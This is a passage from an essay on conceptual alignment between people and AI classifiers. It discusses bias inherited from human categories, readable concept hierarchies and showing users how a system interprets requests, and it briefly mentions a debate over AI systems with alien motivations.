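People's categories can also be wrong. A classifier that learned from people who think whales are fish would repeat the error, and one that learned from prejudiced people could repeat their prejudices. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that human-like models may reflect or even amplify social biases in the data. They also point out that human categories are not much use in fields such as protein folding and drug design, where a model should match physical or mathematical laws.

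Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, who developed AligNet, also write that human judgement is full of flaws and contradictions, so perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable. They suggest looking for ways to learn from human knowledge without adopting human imperfections, but don't explain how to tell the two apart. Similarity answers alone aren't enough, because an answer that reflects a prejudice looks the same as one that reflects knowledge. Someone has to inspect the groups formed from those answers and decide which to keep. A concept hierarchy makes this easier because a person can read it, whereas the same prejudice would be hard to spot in millions of separate answers.

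Mueller similarly argues that people adopt AI systems because the systems do some things better, faster or more cheaply than people can, so there is little sense in giving them human forgetfulness and bias. The program that understood Alice suggests a way round the problem, since it kept an accurate map for its own use and a separate model of her map for working out what she wanted. A medical system could likewise use categories that no doctor would think of, provided it could also predict how a doctor would understand its advice.

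### How much agreement is enough

If harm comes from a gap between what people expect and what a machine does, changing the machine is only one way to close it. Mueller also suggests training users with examples of where a system fails, and designing interfaces that let them explore how it classifies. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) bases its approach on this idea, treating an interaction as safe when people can roughly anticipate how a system might misbehave and can adjust their own behaviour or the setting so that they can still intervene. A classifier that confuses wolves with huskies might be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but not for guarding sheep.

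In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026) also argue that people and AI systems don't need identical concepts. Someone who asks for a poster that will appeal to a five-year-old may imagine bold shapes and very little text, while the AI produces bright colours and cartoons. The person and the AI need to resolve only the differences that affect the task, and a small disagreement about a safety requirement can matter more than a large one about something peripheral. Subramonyam and colleagues propose that systems show how they have interpreted a request so that people can correct the interpretation as well as the result. They develop this proposal through examples and don't test whether it works better than ordinary prompting.

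Continual correction also helps when new situations do not fit old categories. Sotala's series gives the example of aeroplanes, which raised the question of whether owning land includes owning all the air above it. The existing concept of property did not answer this, so courts and legislators had to. An AI system that had copied that concept perfectly would have had no answer either.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that some differences are tolerable in motivations as well. It replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who worry about AI systems with alien motivations. The essay agrees that these would be a problem in a system that pursued long-term goals as hard as it could, but argues that researchers should instead aim for systems that follow instructions safely, which leaves more room for error. But a system that follows instructions still has to interpret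 the words in them, so this argument reduces the need for human-like motives but not for human-like categories.

These alternatives also depend on finding out where a system's categories differ from people's. Users can prepare only for known confusions, and they can resolve a misunderstanding through conversation only if it is noticed. Comparing a model's groupings with people's is one way to find such differences.
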